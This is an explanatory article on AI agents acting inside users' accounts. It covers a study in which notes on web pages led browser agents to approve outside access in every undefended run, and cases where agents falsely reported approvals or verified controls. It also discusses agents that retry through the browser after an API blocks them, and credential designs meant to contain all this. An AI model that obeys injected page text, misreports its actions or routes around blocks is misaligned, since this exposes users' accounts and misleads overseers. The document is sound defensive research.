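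A model without a record of its earlier steps in its context may produce a plausible but false explanation of what it did, so the false explanation need not have been a deliberate lie. Either way, the user can't tell from the answer alone whether the agent read the code, used a saved password or relied on an existing session.

Two records could settle the matter without relying on what the agent says it did. The website's sign-in history might show when someone entered a correct code, but not where that person or agent found it. The agent's software could record that the agent opened the email at 2:14 and entered the code at 2:15.

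### A record the user can act on

*The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes how its writer checked an agent's work. The agent reported that it had deleted 474 files and moved information from notes into a spreadsheet. The writer counted the deletions in the project's version history, opened four files the agent had kept, and compared eight spreadsheet rows with the original notes. Everything matched the agent's summary.

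The writer argues that checking was still worthwhile because the same process had done the work and written the summary. An agent that overlooks something while working will probably also leave it out of its report. Operator's wrong total for the eggs shows that a summary can also introduce errors.

The count covered every deletion, but the writer compared only a sample of eight rows. If 10% of the spreadsheet's rows had been wrong, a random sample of eight would have had about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of containing no errors. The writer would have needed to check 29 rows for a 95% chance of finding a mistake. A complete record of changes is therefore much more useful than a spot check, especially when the agent has changed hundreds of things.

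For each consequential action, the record should include the request the agent's software sent, the values before and after the action, and the service's confirmation. The table shows invented example entries for one of Yue's emails and for the wrong invitation to Dana.

| Part of the record | Deleted email | Dana's invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent | Move message 4821 to the Trash | Invite the contractor's address to Launch as administrator |
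| Value before | In the inbox, unread, labelled "Travel" | Not a member |
| Value after | In the Trash | Invited as administrator |
| Service's confirmation | The mail service reports that it moved message 4821 | The project site lists the pending invitation |
| Agent's summary, kept separately | "I cleaned up your old emails" | "Dana has been added to the launch project" |

Yue could have used the message numbers to restore exactly the emails that the agent had trashed. Otherwise, she might have had to restore everything in the Trash, including emails she had deleted on purpose, or go through it by hand before the 30 days ran out. She could also have used the earlier values to see which emails had been in the inbox and which in the archive.

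The service's confirmation matters most when something interrupts the agent. Suppose the user shuts down the computer just after the agent presses "Invite". The software has recorded the request but not the reply, so the invitation may or may not have gone out. The software should mark the result as unknown until someone checks the project's member list. If the agent tries again without that check, Dana may get two emails.

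The software that carries out the actions should write this record and store it where the agent can't edit it. The agent's summary is still worth keeping, because the user can compare the agent's account with what happened. If the summary lists someone as a viewer and the service lists them as an administrator, the user knows to check that permission first.

A detailed record can itself become a security risk. It should show that the agent used a login code and which email the code came from, but not the code itself. For a password change, it should include the account and the time, but not the old or new password. The user would then know which password to reset, though she couldn't recover the old one from the record.

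## An experiment in which agents approved access nobody had requested

Yue's agent ignored its own user's instructions, but agents can also follow instructions from other people. In a study from October 2026, Hossen asked browser agents to summarise a page or finish some setup work. In every run without a defence, text on the pages led the agents to give outsiders access to the user's account.

### The compiler and the billing file

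Security researchers call this kind of mistake the confused deputy problem. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could tell the compiler which file to save its debugging notes in. The operating system let the compiler write to any file in its own directory because the compiler recorded usage statistics there. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One user gave the compiler the name of the billing file, and the compiler wrote debugging notes over the records.

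The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, only because it had to save statistics. In Hardy's words, the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", and it had no way to specify which one to use for each file.

Tymshare's engineers struggled to fix this with more rules. If the compiler refused to write to any file in that directory, it would also block people who had a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused to write only to the billing file, someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user could then only give the compiler files she was already entitled to change.

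*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) calls a browser with an agent "a textbook confused deputy". The session supplies the authority, as Tymshare's operating system did, and a web page can supply the object, such as the app to approve or the address to enter in a form.

The comparison isn't exact. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, a model's decisions depend on the text it reads and partly on chance, and the harmful request arrives inside a document or an email instead of as a command. Authority may also pass through several agents. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent summarise invoices, and a message in the inbox gets it to request a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only, and the payment service accepts the valid credential and makes the payment.

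Websites already defend against a similar trick, in which one site makes the user's browser send a request to another. They usually check that the request came from their own form. This check doesn't stop a misled agent, because the agent submits the request through that form.

### Two tasks that authorised no access

Hossen's agents ran on Browser Use with either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The websites were synthetic and ran on a local server, which treated every request as coming from the signed-in user.

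In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of an update about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page described approval on another site as a routine step that was required first, and linked to a consent screen, where users choose whether to give an outside app access to their account. The app was called Billing Export Helper, and the screen showed the requested access as a code containing the word "privileged". Attackers already trick people into approving such requests, which is known as consent phishing, but in this scenario the agent could approve the request in the user's place.

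In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide listed an outside address to receive the account's billing events, and a settings page had a form for adding it. Hossen counts adding the address as unauthorised because the user never chose it. This is more debatable than the first case, since the user did ask for setup work. If her own finance team had written the guide, she would probably have wanted the agent to add the address.

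Neither note contained an instruction to disregard the task, but the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs without a defence, 53 with the consent screen and 20 with the billing events. In one report, GPT-5.5 told the user that it had verified the access request and approved it, so the export could go ahead. Hossen also tried a consent screen with instructions to review the app, the workspace and the access code before approving, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved every time.

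No agent tried to approve an app or add an address in the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the misleading one. This is a weak comparison for the consent screen, because the harmless page also had no link to that screen. The 20 runs about billing events are more informative, because the guide still linked to the settings page, and the agents left the form alone.

### Telling the model the rule

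Instructing the model not to approve unrequested access did not reliably stop it. Hossen added an instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt that only the user's task could authorise an approval, that text on web pages was untrusted, and that the model should refuse unrelated requests for access and still finish the summary. The model approved the app anyway in 7 of 10 runs. It also failed to complete 1 of 10 approvals that the user had explicitly requested.

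With only ten runs, the result is consistent with an approval rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and the drop from 10 approvals to 7 could be chance. Even a 35% approval rate would be far too high for a safeguard on account access.

Yue thought that her instruction had vanished when the software shortened the conversation. That is unlikely to have happened in this experiment, because each run lasted at most 12 steps and the pages were short. The model almost certainly still had the rule in its context when it pressed the button.

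The same instruction seemed more effective on an earlier version of the pages, where the model approved the app in 1 of 10 runs. In that version, the web addresses named each party's role, the page's code marked the note as untrusted, and the consent screen used standard phrases such as "Authorize app". The model may have been responding to these labels instead of comparing the request with the task. A company that tested its instruction only on labelled pages could conclude that it stops nine in ten attacks, when it might stop three in ten on unlabelled pages.

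Stronger models can do better with written rules. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on requests designed to make it break a company's policy, for example by transferring more than the permitted amount. It broke the policy in over 98% of these cases when it hadn't been given the rules, and still did so in 13% to 15% when it had. It also refused about 9% of harmless requests. The improper requests came from the user, and the agent worked through software commands instead of web pages, so these rates don't carry over to consent screens.

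This can happen without anyone attacking the agent. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of how well agents follow long workplace manuals, includes a case that depended on approval from the company's Controller, a senior finance role. Although the model had already looked up every fact it needed to handle the case correctly, it treated a man who didn't hold that role as the Controller and cleared the item. It then wrote to the real Controller, confirming that all items above $5,000 had documented approval.

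*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them wherever ordinary software could enforce the rule. Some rules are too vague for software to enforce, such as one that tells a model not to flatter its user. A rule against approving apps the user didn't name is precise enough, provided the software knows which apps she named.

### Checking the request against the task

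Hossen's alternative is to have the service compare each request with the user's task. The check works in five steps:

1. Before the agent opens any page, software reads the task and lists the access changes it names. A request for a summary produces an empty list.
2. The service receives the list.
3. The agent works as usual. Nothing in its prompt mentions the check.
4. When the agent submits an approval, the service looks up the pending request and compares the app and the account with the list. For billing events, it compares the submitted address with the list character by character.
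5. If everything matches, the service completes the action. If not, it shows an error page.

Text on a page can therefore change the agent's requests but has no effect on which requests the service accepts. The table shows how many runs completed the access change.

| Situation | Consent screen | Billing events |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading note, no defence | 53 of 53 | 20 of 20 |
| Misleading note, rule in the model's prompt | 7 of 10 | Not tested |
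| Misleading note, service checks the request | 0 of 53 | 0 of 17 |
| User's task names the change, service checks the request | 53 of 53 | 20 of 20 |

The check let through all 73 changes that users had asked for (bottom row). A service that rejected everything would also stop every attack, but it would block these changes too.

The agents were just as misled with the check as before. They submitted the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, and some tried again after the error, making 103 requests in total. A check that applied only to the first attempt would not have blocked the retries.

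*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates the agent's decision from its effect more directly. The experiment recorded a model's request, then submitted it unchanged with a broad credential and with credentials limited to the task. It covered 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. With the broad credential, 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions made after reading malicious text led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With the limited credentials, none did, and no permitted requests were blocked.

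The design nearly guaranteed that zero, because Hagverdiyev wrote the correct limits for every task in advance. The five models were also small enough to run on a local computer. The more useful figure is the 1,649 harmful actions that went through with the broad credential, all of which the narrower credentials stopped.

Checks like these may also help agents finish their work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that applying a few simple rules just before an action can raise the share of tasks completed correctly. An agent can try something else after a mistake is blocked, whereas a wrong change to the data can make the task impossible to complete.

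### When the page names a different account

Hossen also tested a case much closer to choosing the wrong Dana. The user asked the agent to approve Billing Export Helper for an account called Billing Workspace Archive. The page and the consent screen referred to Billing Workspace instead, so the right app was requesting access to the wrong account.

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all 5 runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 submitted nothing in 8 runs and explained that the account on the screen didn't match the one in the task. If the list had contained only the app's name, the service would have accepted all 5 approvals.

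GPT-5.5 had approved the same app in all 8 undefended runs where the user had asked only for a summary. It seems to have been good at noticing when two account names conflicted, but not at noticing when the user had authorised no account. If that holds more widely, a capable agent might refuse to invite the contractor when told to invite the designer, but accept any role suggested on a page when the user hasn't mentioned one.

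### What the agents told their users

Even when the check blocked the request, the misleading note still affected the agent's final answer. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent runs, the agent listed approving the access as a next step for its reader, usually in the note's words. In two others, it said that the access had been approved, although the service had rejected the request. The agent never mentioned that the note's instruction was outside the task.

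A user who followed this advice would open the consent screen and approve the app herself. That would be ordinary consent phishing, except that the suggestion would come from her own assistant. A check that applies only to agents wouldn't stop her, because she would be the one clicking.

The wording of the error page probably made some difference. In the billing events scenario, the page said that the service couldn't add the address, and every agent reported the failure correctly. In the consent scenario, it said only that the review could not be completed, which sounds like unfinished work. A clearer message might say that the user's task didn't include giving this app access.

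The service should also tell the user directly what it blocked. An email saying that an agent had tried to approve Billing Export Helper without authorisation would give her a reason to distrust the advice.

### Would it work on real services?

It is uncertain how often such attacks would succeed outside this experiment. Each scenario had one misleading note, placed prominently on the page. When Hossen put a less direct note in small print on the labelled pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the app in 4 of 10 runs instead of all 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 4 of 10 to none. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which Hossen didn't test. Most combinations of model and scenario had only 5 to 10 runs, all on the same few pages, so 73 out of 73 doesn't mean that agents in general would fail every time.

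The local server also lacked some protections that real services have, such as asking the user to sign in again or sending the request to an administrator. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas, a commercial browser.

The check works only if the list is correct. Hossen's software recognised only two kinds of sentence as authorising a change and produced an empty list for everything else. Real users phrase requests in many ways, so a deployed version would need a model to interpret them, and that model would make mistakes.

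*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how often models select the wrong permissions. The system runs inside the browser, where it reads the task, selects from permissions that each website has defined in advance, asks the user to confirm them and blocks every other request. Three leading models selected the right permissions for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and kind of site. On shopping tasks that required exact values, such as a spending limit, they got both the permissions and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. In one error, a user wanted a sofa under $300 added to a wish list, but the model granted permission to put it in the shopping cart.

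If the list is wrong, the service may block an invitation the user wanted or accept one she didn't. She might catch the error when confirming the list, but people are not very careful about approvals. At least she would be checking one short list, written without any text from the web pages, instead of answering a series of separate questions.

Vague requests are a more basic difficulty, because both systems give the agent no access when the task doesn't specify what it needs. If a user asked the agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide, Hossen's check would reject the guide's billing address even if an honest colleague had supplied it. The user would have to repeat the request with the address included. Every address in the experiment's guides belonged to the attacker, so the results don't show how often this would frustrate people.

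In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that any fixed rule has a drawback like this. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that trusts such claims will sometimes pay when the claim is false, and an agent that ignores them all will sometimes withhold a legitimate refund. The argument is persuasive when the agent cannot verify the approval. For account access, though, the user is usually available to confirm it, and restating a request is much less of a problem for her than having an outsider read her billing data for months.

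Hossen's version also needs the service to recognise that an agent is using the session and to receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter. A company that runs agents on its own software can arrange both. In other cases, the list might be included in a credential issued for one task, an approach related to Sharma, Jiang and colleagues' *PAuth*.

ceLLMate avoids some of these requirements because the browser does the checking. When Meng and colleagues ran scripts for 12 attacks on the software site GitLab, including one that added the attacker as a collaborator, it blocked all of them. But someone has to describe what each of a site's requests does, and the researchers wrote descriptions for 51 GitLab actions by hand. The browser also can't fully check a consent screen if the details of the pending request are stored only at the service. An invitation is easier, because the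 person, project and role are normally all in the request that the browser sends.

A check at one form also doesn't cover other routes to the same result. If the project site let the agent create a public invitation link, someone could join without using the "Invite" form. The service would need to apply the check to invitation links too.

### Checking Dana's invitation

Because "add Dana to the launch project" fits several invitations, a strict version of the check would start with an empty list and block everything. Adding detail to the list lets the right invitation through, but the agent or a page can still set any detail the list omits. The table assumes the user wants the designer to join as a viewer.

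| What the list allows | Contractor as viewer | Designer as administrator | Designer as viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Anyone called Dana, as a viewer of Launch | Accepted | Blocked | Accepted |
| The designer's email address, in any role on Launch | Blocked | Accepted | Accepted |
| The designer's email address, as a viewer of Launch | Blocked | Blocked | Accepted |

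Hossen's check would need to be stricter here than it was in the experiment, where it compared the app and the account with the user's task but took the extent of the access from the service's own pending request. An equivalent check for Dana would verify the person and the project but accept whatever role was on the form. A comment claiming that all new members need administrator rights could then still lead the agent to grant them.

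At the start, the user may not know Dana's email address or which roles the site offers, so the agent could look them up and ask the user to choose. Software outside the model should then add that choice to the list, using the address and role from the site's own records. If the model wrote the options, it could put the contractor's address next to the designer's job title, and the service would enforce the wrong choice. *The Verifiable Action Card* similarly says that users should check confirmations of irreversible actions against ground truth.

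The comparison also has to cover the rest of the form, including the preselected box that would give the designer access to every future project.

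## Giving the agent its own limited credential

Hossen's check needs information about the agent and its task that a borrowed session doesn't carry. A delegated token, which is the agent's own credential, can carry that information. It also lets the user withdraw the agent's access without changing her password or signing herself out.

### How a program gets access without a password

OAuth, a widely used web standard, lets one program act in a user's account at another service. Suppose the project site has an API (an interface for other programs) and the user wants to connect her agent to it:

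1. The agent's software sends her browser to the project site's authorisation page, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. She signs in on that page, so the agent never receives her password.
3. The site shows her the requested permissions, and she approves or refuses them.
4. If she approves, the site returns a one-time code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token.
5. The agent sends the token with each request. The site checks that the token is valid and covers the action.

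This protects her only if she handles the third step herself. In Hossen's experiment, agents approved such requests in the user's place.

Each permission in the list is a scope, a label the service has defined in advance, such as "read members" or "invite members". An agent with only the "invite members" scope can't delete the project, even if it misunderstands its task.

An ordinary token may still not show that an agent was involved. South describes tokens with two fields, one for the user who gave the authority and one for the agent using it. If the agent used such a token and invited the wrong Dana, the site's log would show that the agent sent the invitation on the user's behalf.

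### Three linked tokens

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes a way to add agents to OpenID Connect, the sign-in system built on OAuth. Users already sign in to many sites through an OpenID provider, such as Google, which confirms who they are. Under the proposal, the user signs in to her provider, registers her agent there and issues a token that lets the agent act for her. The agent's maker could handle the registration in the background.

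| Token | Contents |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who the user is, as in an ordinary sign-in |
| Agent-ID token | A unique identifier for the agent, and optionally its capabilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the limits on the agent, an expiry time or a way to revoke it, and the user's signature |

The service accepts the delegation token only if it refers to a valid user and a valid agent. The token can also include a summary of the agent's goal, which the project site could compare with an invitation.

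A token that lists the agent's limitations can also be useful. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent signs in to a medical portal with the doctor's own credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment that the agent can't process, and the doctor overlooks the agent's caveat that it didn't use everything. If the token had specified that the agent reads only text, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

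The user describes the limits in ordinary language, a model translates them into formal rules, and she reviews the result. South and colleagues recommend concentrating on which resources the agent can reach, because files and folders are easier to list than tasks. This is a sensible way to keep an agent out of the salary sheet, but a rule that gives it access only to the Launch project would still let it invite either Dana to that project, in any role.

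The paper acknowledges other drawbacks. The user has to sign in separately for each service, and the OpenID provider can track which services her agent visits. The paper leaves for future work the question of how reliably models translate the rules.

### From "may invite members" to one invitation

Suppose a user wants an agent to send one invitation in a workspace with 50 colleagues, 20 projects and three roles. The scope "invite members" covers 50 × 20 × 3 = 3,000 different invitations, before counting people outside the company.

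*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by distinguishing an operator, such as "invite", from an operation, such as "invite the designer to Launch as a viewer". Scopes normally cover operators. A service could define a scope for each operation, but the project site would need 3,000 of them, and a bank can't define one for every possible amount and recipient.

A more practical solution is to put the details in the request for access. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, specify a standard way to do this. Their examples include a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. An entry for Dana, with invented names and values, might look like this:

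```
{
  "type": "project_invitation",
  "actions": ["invite"],
  "identifier": "launch",
  "privileges": ["viewer"],
  "invitee": "dana@design.example"
}
```

The service shows the user these details when it asks for her consent, and then enforces them. It must reject an entry that leaves out a required field, so if the project site requires the role field, the agent can't get a token that leaves the role open.

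Mistakes are still possible because, under the standard's common fields, an entry with several values covers every combination of them. Suppose the user wants the agent to read files and write comments. If one entry lists "read" and "write" as actions and "files" and "comments" as data, the agent can also write to the files. The user needs separate entries for reading files and writing comments.

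A detailed permission also needs a limit on how often the agent can use it. South suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of actions, which would work well for one invitation. A number is harder to choose for "clean up my inbox", where each deletion may look reasonable but 3,000 of them would not. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls limits on the combined effect of many actions one of the main unsolved problems.

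Circumstances can change after the service issues a token. If Dana leaves the company that afternoon, the token still permits the invitation. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes checking current conditions at each request. For example, an agent could be allowed to read email only while it is on the company's network.

A permitted action can also create something new for the agent to control. An agent with permission to create a project may become its owner, with the power to invite anyone. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) argues for a separate check when an authorised action gives the agent a resource that the original permission didn't cover.

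### Deriving the permission from the request

Filling in every field can take as long as sending the invitation. Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, instead derives the permission from the user's own description of the task:

1. The user reviews a specific task and signs its text, so the agent can't alter it.
2. Each service involved receives the text. A language model at the service translates it into a short program, without reading any web pages or emails that could contain a prompt injection.
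3. Ordinary software extracts from the program the exact requests that the service should expect.
4. The service compares each of the agent's requests with that list. If one matches, it goes ahead without a question. If not, the service asks the user.

Some values aren't known when the user writes the task. In the paper's main example, she asks the agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is above $1,000. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure. Chase checks the signature, calculates a quarter of the balance and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

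The same method could help with the two Danas. If the user wrote "the Dana listed under Design in our staff directory", the directory could sign the designer's email address. The project site would then block an invitation to the contractor, even if the agent had confused the two.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping. They also made 634 requests that departed from those tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition.

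| Version of the tasks | Completed without asking the user | Unrelated or altered requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Reworded to include missing details | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

In one of the original tasks, which resembles Dana's invitation, the user asks the agent to invite "our new colleague" to Slack and add her to the "necessary channels". The details are in someone else's message. The reworded task gives the colleague's name, email address and two channels. The perfect score in the second row therefore depends on someone supplying those details before the agent starts. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent could look them up and ask the user to approve the new wording.

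Once the service has the right rule, ordinary software will reject any request with a different amount or recipient, so the 634 stopped requests are less impressive than they look. The experiment mainly tested whether models could correctly translate 100 tasks into rules, and the researchers had written the reworded tasks to be clear. Two researchers checked all 100 translations by hand and found no errors. Translation was less reliable in the tests of ceLLMate, especially when tasks required exact values.

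Sharma and colleagues argue that a bad translation will usually cause only an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match a wrong request by chance. Their argument is convincing for bank account numbers but much less so for roles, because the project site has only three.

Suppose the service's model and the agent each get the role wrong 5% of the time, and each picks one of the two wrong roles at random. If their errors are independent, both will pick the same wrong role in

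0.05 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125% of invitations, or 1 in 800.

If the service and the agent always misread the same requests in the same way, the rate is 1 in 20. This is plausible because they may use the same model.

PAuth also relies on the user to review every task carefully. If she approves "the Dana at the agency" by mistake, the service will enforce what she approved. Each service receives the whole text of the task, so if she writes "tell my landlord I'm moving out and add Dana to Launch", the project site also receives the part about her move.

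### The same invitation with three credentials

The table compares the ways of letting an agent in, assuming that the user wants the designer to join Launch as a viewer.

| | Borrowed session | Token with a scope | Task-scoped permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service can verify | This browser is signed in as the user | The agent may invite members | The agent may invite the designer's address to Launch as a viewer |
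| The agent deletes the project | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| It invites the contractor | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| It makes the designer an administrator | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| It adds her to all future projects | Allowed | Allowed, if invitations have that option | Blocked, if the permission covers that option |
| It invites somebody else next week | Allowed while the session lasts | Allowed while the token lasts | Blocked |
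| The user named the wrong Dana | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

"Blocked" can mean that the service asks the user, as PAuth does, so a careless approval could still let the wrong invitation through.

These limits apply only to requests made with the token. If the agent also has a browser in which the user is signed in, it can open the project's page after the API rejects a request and click "Invite" there. It might do so without any malicious instruction, since agents often finish a task by trying another route. A user who gives her agent a limited token should therefore keep the agent out of her signed-in browser, at least for that site.

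### When the service asks the user to sign in again

When a browser is already signed in, the main protection for sensitive settings is still to make the user sign in again. Whether this stops an agent depends on the proof of identity the service requires.

| Proof | How an agent might supply it |
|---|---|
| Current password | The user has given it to the agent, or the browser fills it in |
| Code sent by email | The agent can read the mailbox |
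| Code sent by text message | The user passes it on, or her messages appear on a computer the agent controls |
| Approval on the user's phone | It can't, unless it can also operate the phone |

If the agent can read the user's mailbox, as Instinct reportedly could, an emailed code no longer shows that the user agreed. The agent's software could hide those emails from it, as Meta's vault for Hatch was meant to do, but the software would have to recognise them reliably.

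Even when a site requires a password that the agent doesn't have, the user may approve the wrong action. Suppose she asks the agent to make Dana the designer an administrator, and it selects Dana the contractor. The site asks for a password, and the user types it because she was expecting to approve a role change. This proves her identity, but nobody has checked which Dana is on the form. If the site then doesn't ask for the password again for ten minutes, the agent can change other roles during that time.

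A better request would describe the change. South recommends a standard called CIBA, which sends an approval request to a device the user has with her. She can answer when convenient while the agent does other work. The request can include a message such as "Make dana@agency.example an administrator of Launch". CIBA lets the agent supply this message, but the service should write it from the pending change, because an agent that has confused the two Danas may also describe the wrong one.

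Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that CIBA can't keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. That is a good reason to reserve CIBA for rare, serious changes, such as setting a new password or adding an administrator.

### What exists so far

The basic parts of a limited credential are standardized, but those designed specifically for agents are mostly drafts or research. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, approved Rich Authorization Requests as a "Proposed Standard" in May 2023. Despite that label, developers can already use it.

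| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth access tokens and scopes | Standard, in wide use |
| Rich Authorization Requests | IETF Proposed Standard since May 2023 |
| Automatic discovery of which details a service accepts | IETF draft, June 2026 |
| AIMS, a broader design for agent identity | Individual IETF draft, with its security sections unfinished in April 2026 |
| Delegation token by South and colleagues | Research proposal |
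| PAuth | Research prototype |

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) lets each service define its own types of permission, so one project site might call a role "viewer" and another "read-only member". The June 2026 draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) points out that the standard doesn't include a way for a program to find out which details a service expects. Developers have to arrange this separately for each service, which is manageable for a bank's payment partners but not for an agent that might visit any website.

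Adoption has gone furthest with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to outside tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public MCP repositories. MCP uses OAuth to control access, but Zhou and Zhang (2026) say in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that it standardises only coarse scopes. An agent that connects to a project site through MCP may therefore still get permission to invite anyone.

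MCP governs how an agent gets access to a tool, but not how the tool gets access to the service behind it. In October 2025, South reported that a tool's access to a service such as Salesforce often relied on custom arrangements. If the tool holds a broad token for the project site, the site can't enforce the agent's narrower limits because it has no information about them.

Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, according to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues. Others let agents share a key or use an employee's credentials, which makes it hard to withdraw one agent's access without cutting off whoever else uses the same credential.

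For consumers, the session's advantage is that it already exists. An agent can use a site the user signed in to last week, without a new agreement between the site and the agent's maker. Connecting the agent to 20 sites through OAuth could mean 20 sign-ins and 20 consent screens. Many sites have no API for the change the user wants, or none that is open to the agent. PAuth can't help in those cases, because it assumes that a suitable API exists. People's account tasks are spread across so many sites that even full support from the largest services would leave most of those tasks on ordinary web pages.

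Web Bot Auth, another proposal at the IETF, is designed for those pages. It adds a cryptographic signature to an agent's web requests so that a site can verify which company's agent is visiting. Browserbase, Cloudflare and Vercel, which provide services for agents and websites, have worked together on it. The signature identifies the agent's platform but doesn't limit what the agent may do for its user. A site could also use the signature to block all of that company's agents, even if the user wanted to let one in.

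## Amazon v. Perplexity and the banks: whose permission counts and who bears the loss

Amazon tried to keep Perplexity's agent out of its store, even when customers wanted to use it. The resulting lawsuit led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on agents that act in users' accounts. The ruling concerns an anti-hacking law and doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing or sends money to the wrong person. That depends mostly on older rules about payments and contracts.

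### From the first lawsuit to the amended one

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Comet's agent, called the Assistant, shopped there anyway. Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by AI agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it by making the agent look like an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

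Part of the dispute was about the user-agent string, a label a browser sends to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to send one showing that an agent was active. Amazon said it would have used such a label to block the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to keep the agent off Amazon while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in her view, Amazon had not authorised the access and its customers' permission didn't change that.

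The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on 4 August. Two weeks later Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the injunction (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

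Amazon then amended its complaint. It now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December the trial judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The court has not yet reached a final judgment.

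### Who "accessed" Amazon

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The appeals court considered only the first of these. It used the Supreme Court's definition of access from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which is entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a folder or database.

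The court therefore had to work out which computer enters Amazon's. For the technical details it relied on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which a digital-rights group filed with four other organisations. The Assistant works like this:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
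3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The browser carries out the instruction and sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers directly. Nor had it entered them through the Assistant. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The court held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and the customer was the person using it.

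The court supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA allows lawsuits but also carries criminal penalties. If Perplexity had broken it, prosecutors might have been able to charge ordinary shoppers with helping, and the court doubted that Congress wanted that.

The court held that Perplexity was probably not the one accessing Amazon, so it had no need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised. It therefore did not rule on whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal.

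The court also said little about what the user authorised within her account. Suppose she asks Comet to add Dana to the launch project, meaning the designer, and it invites a contractor with the same name. On the court's reasoning, she is the one who accessed the project site, but that doesn't settle whether she agreed to the invitation.

### Amazon's arguments

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the same court. Power Ventures ran a service that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The court held that after Facebook told Power Ventures to stop, the company needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that this rule applied even where users had voluntarily shared their passwords. Amazon had also told Perplexity to stop, and Judge Chesney followed *Power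 Ventures*.

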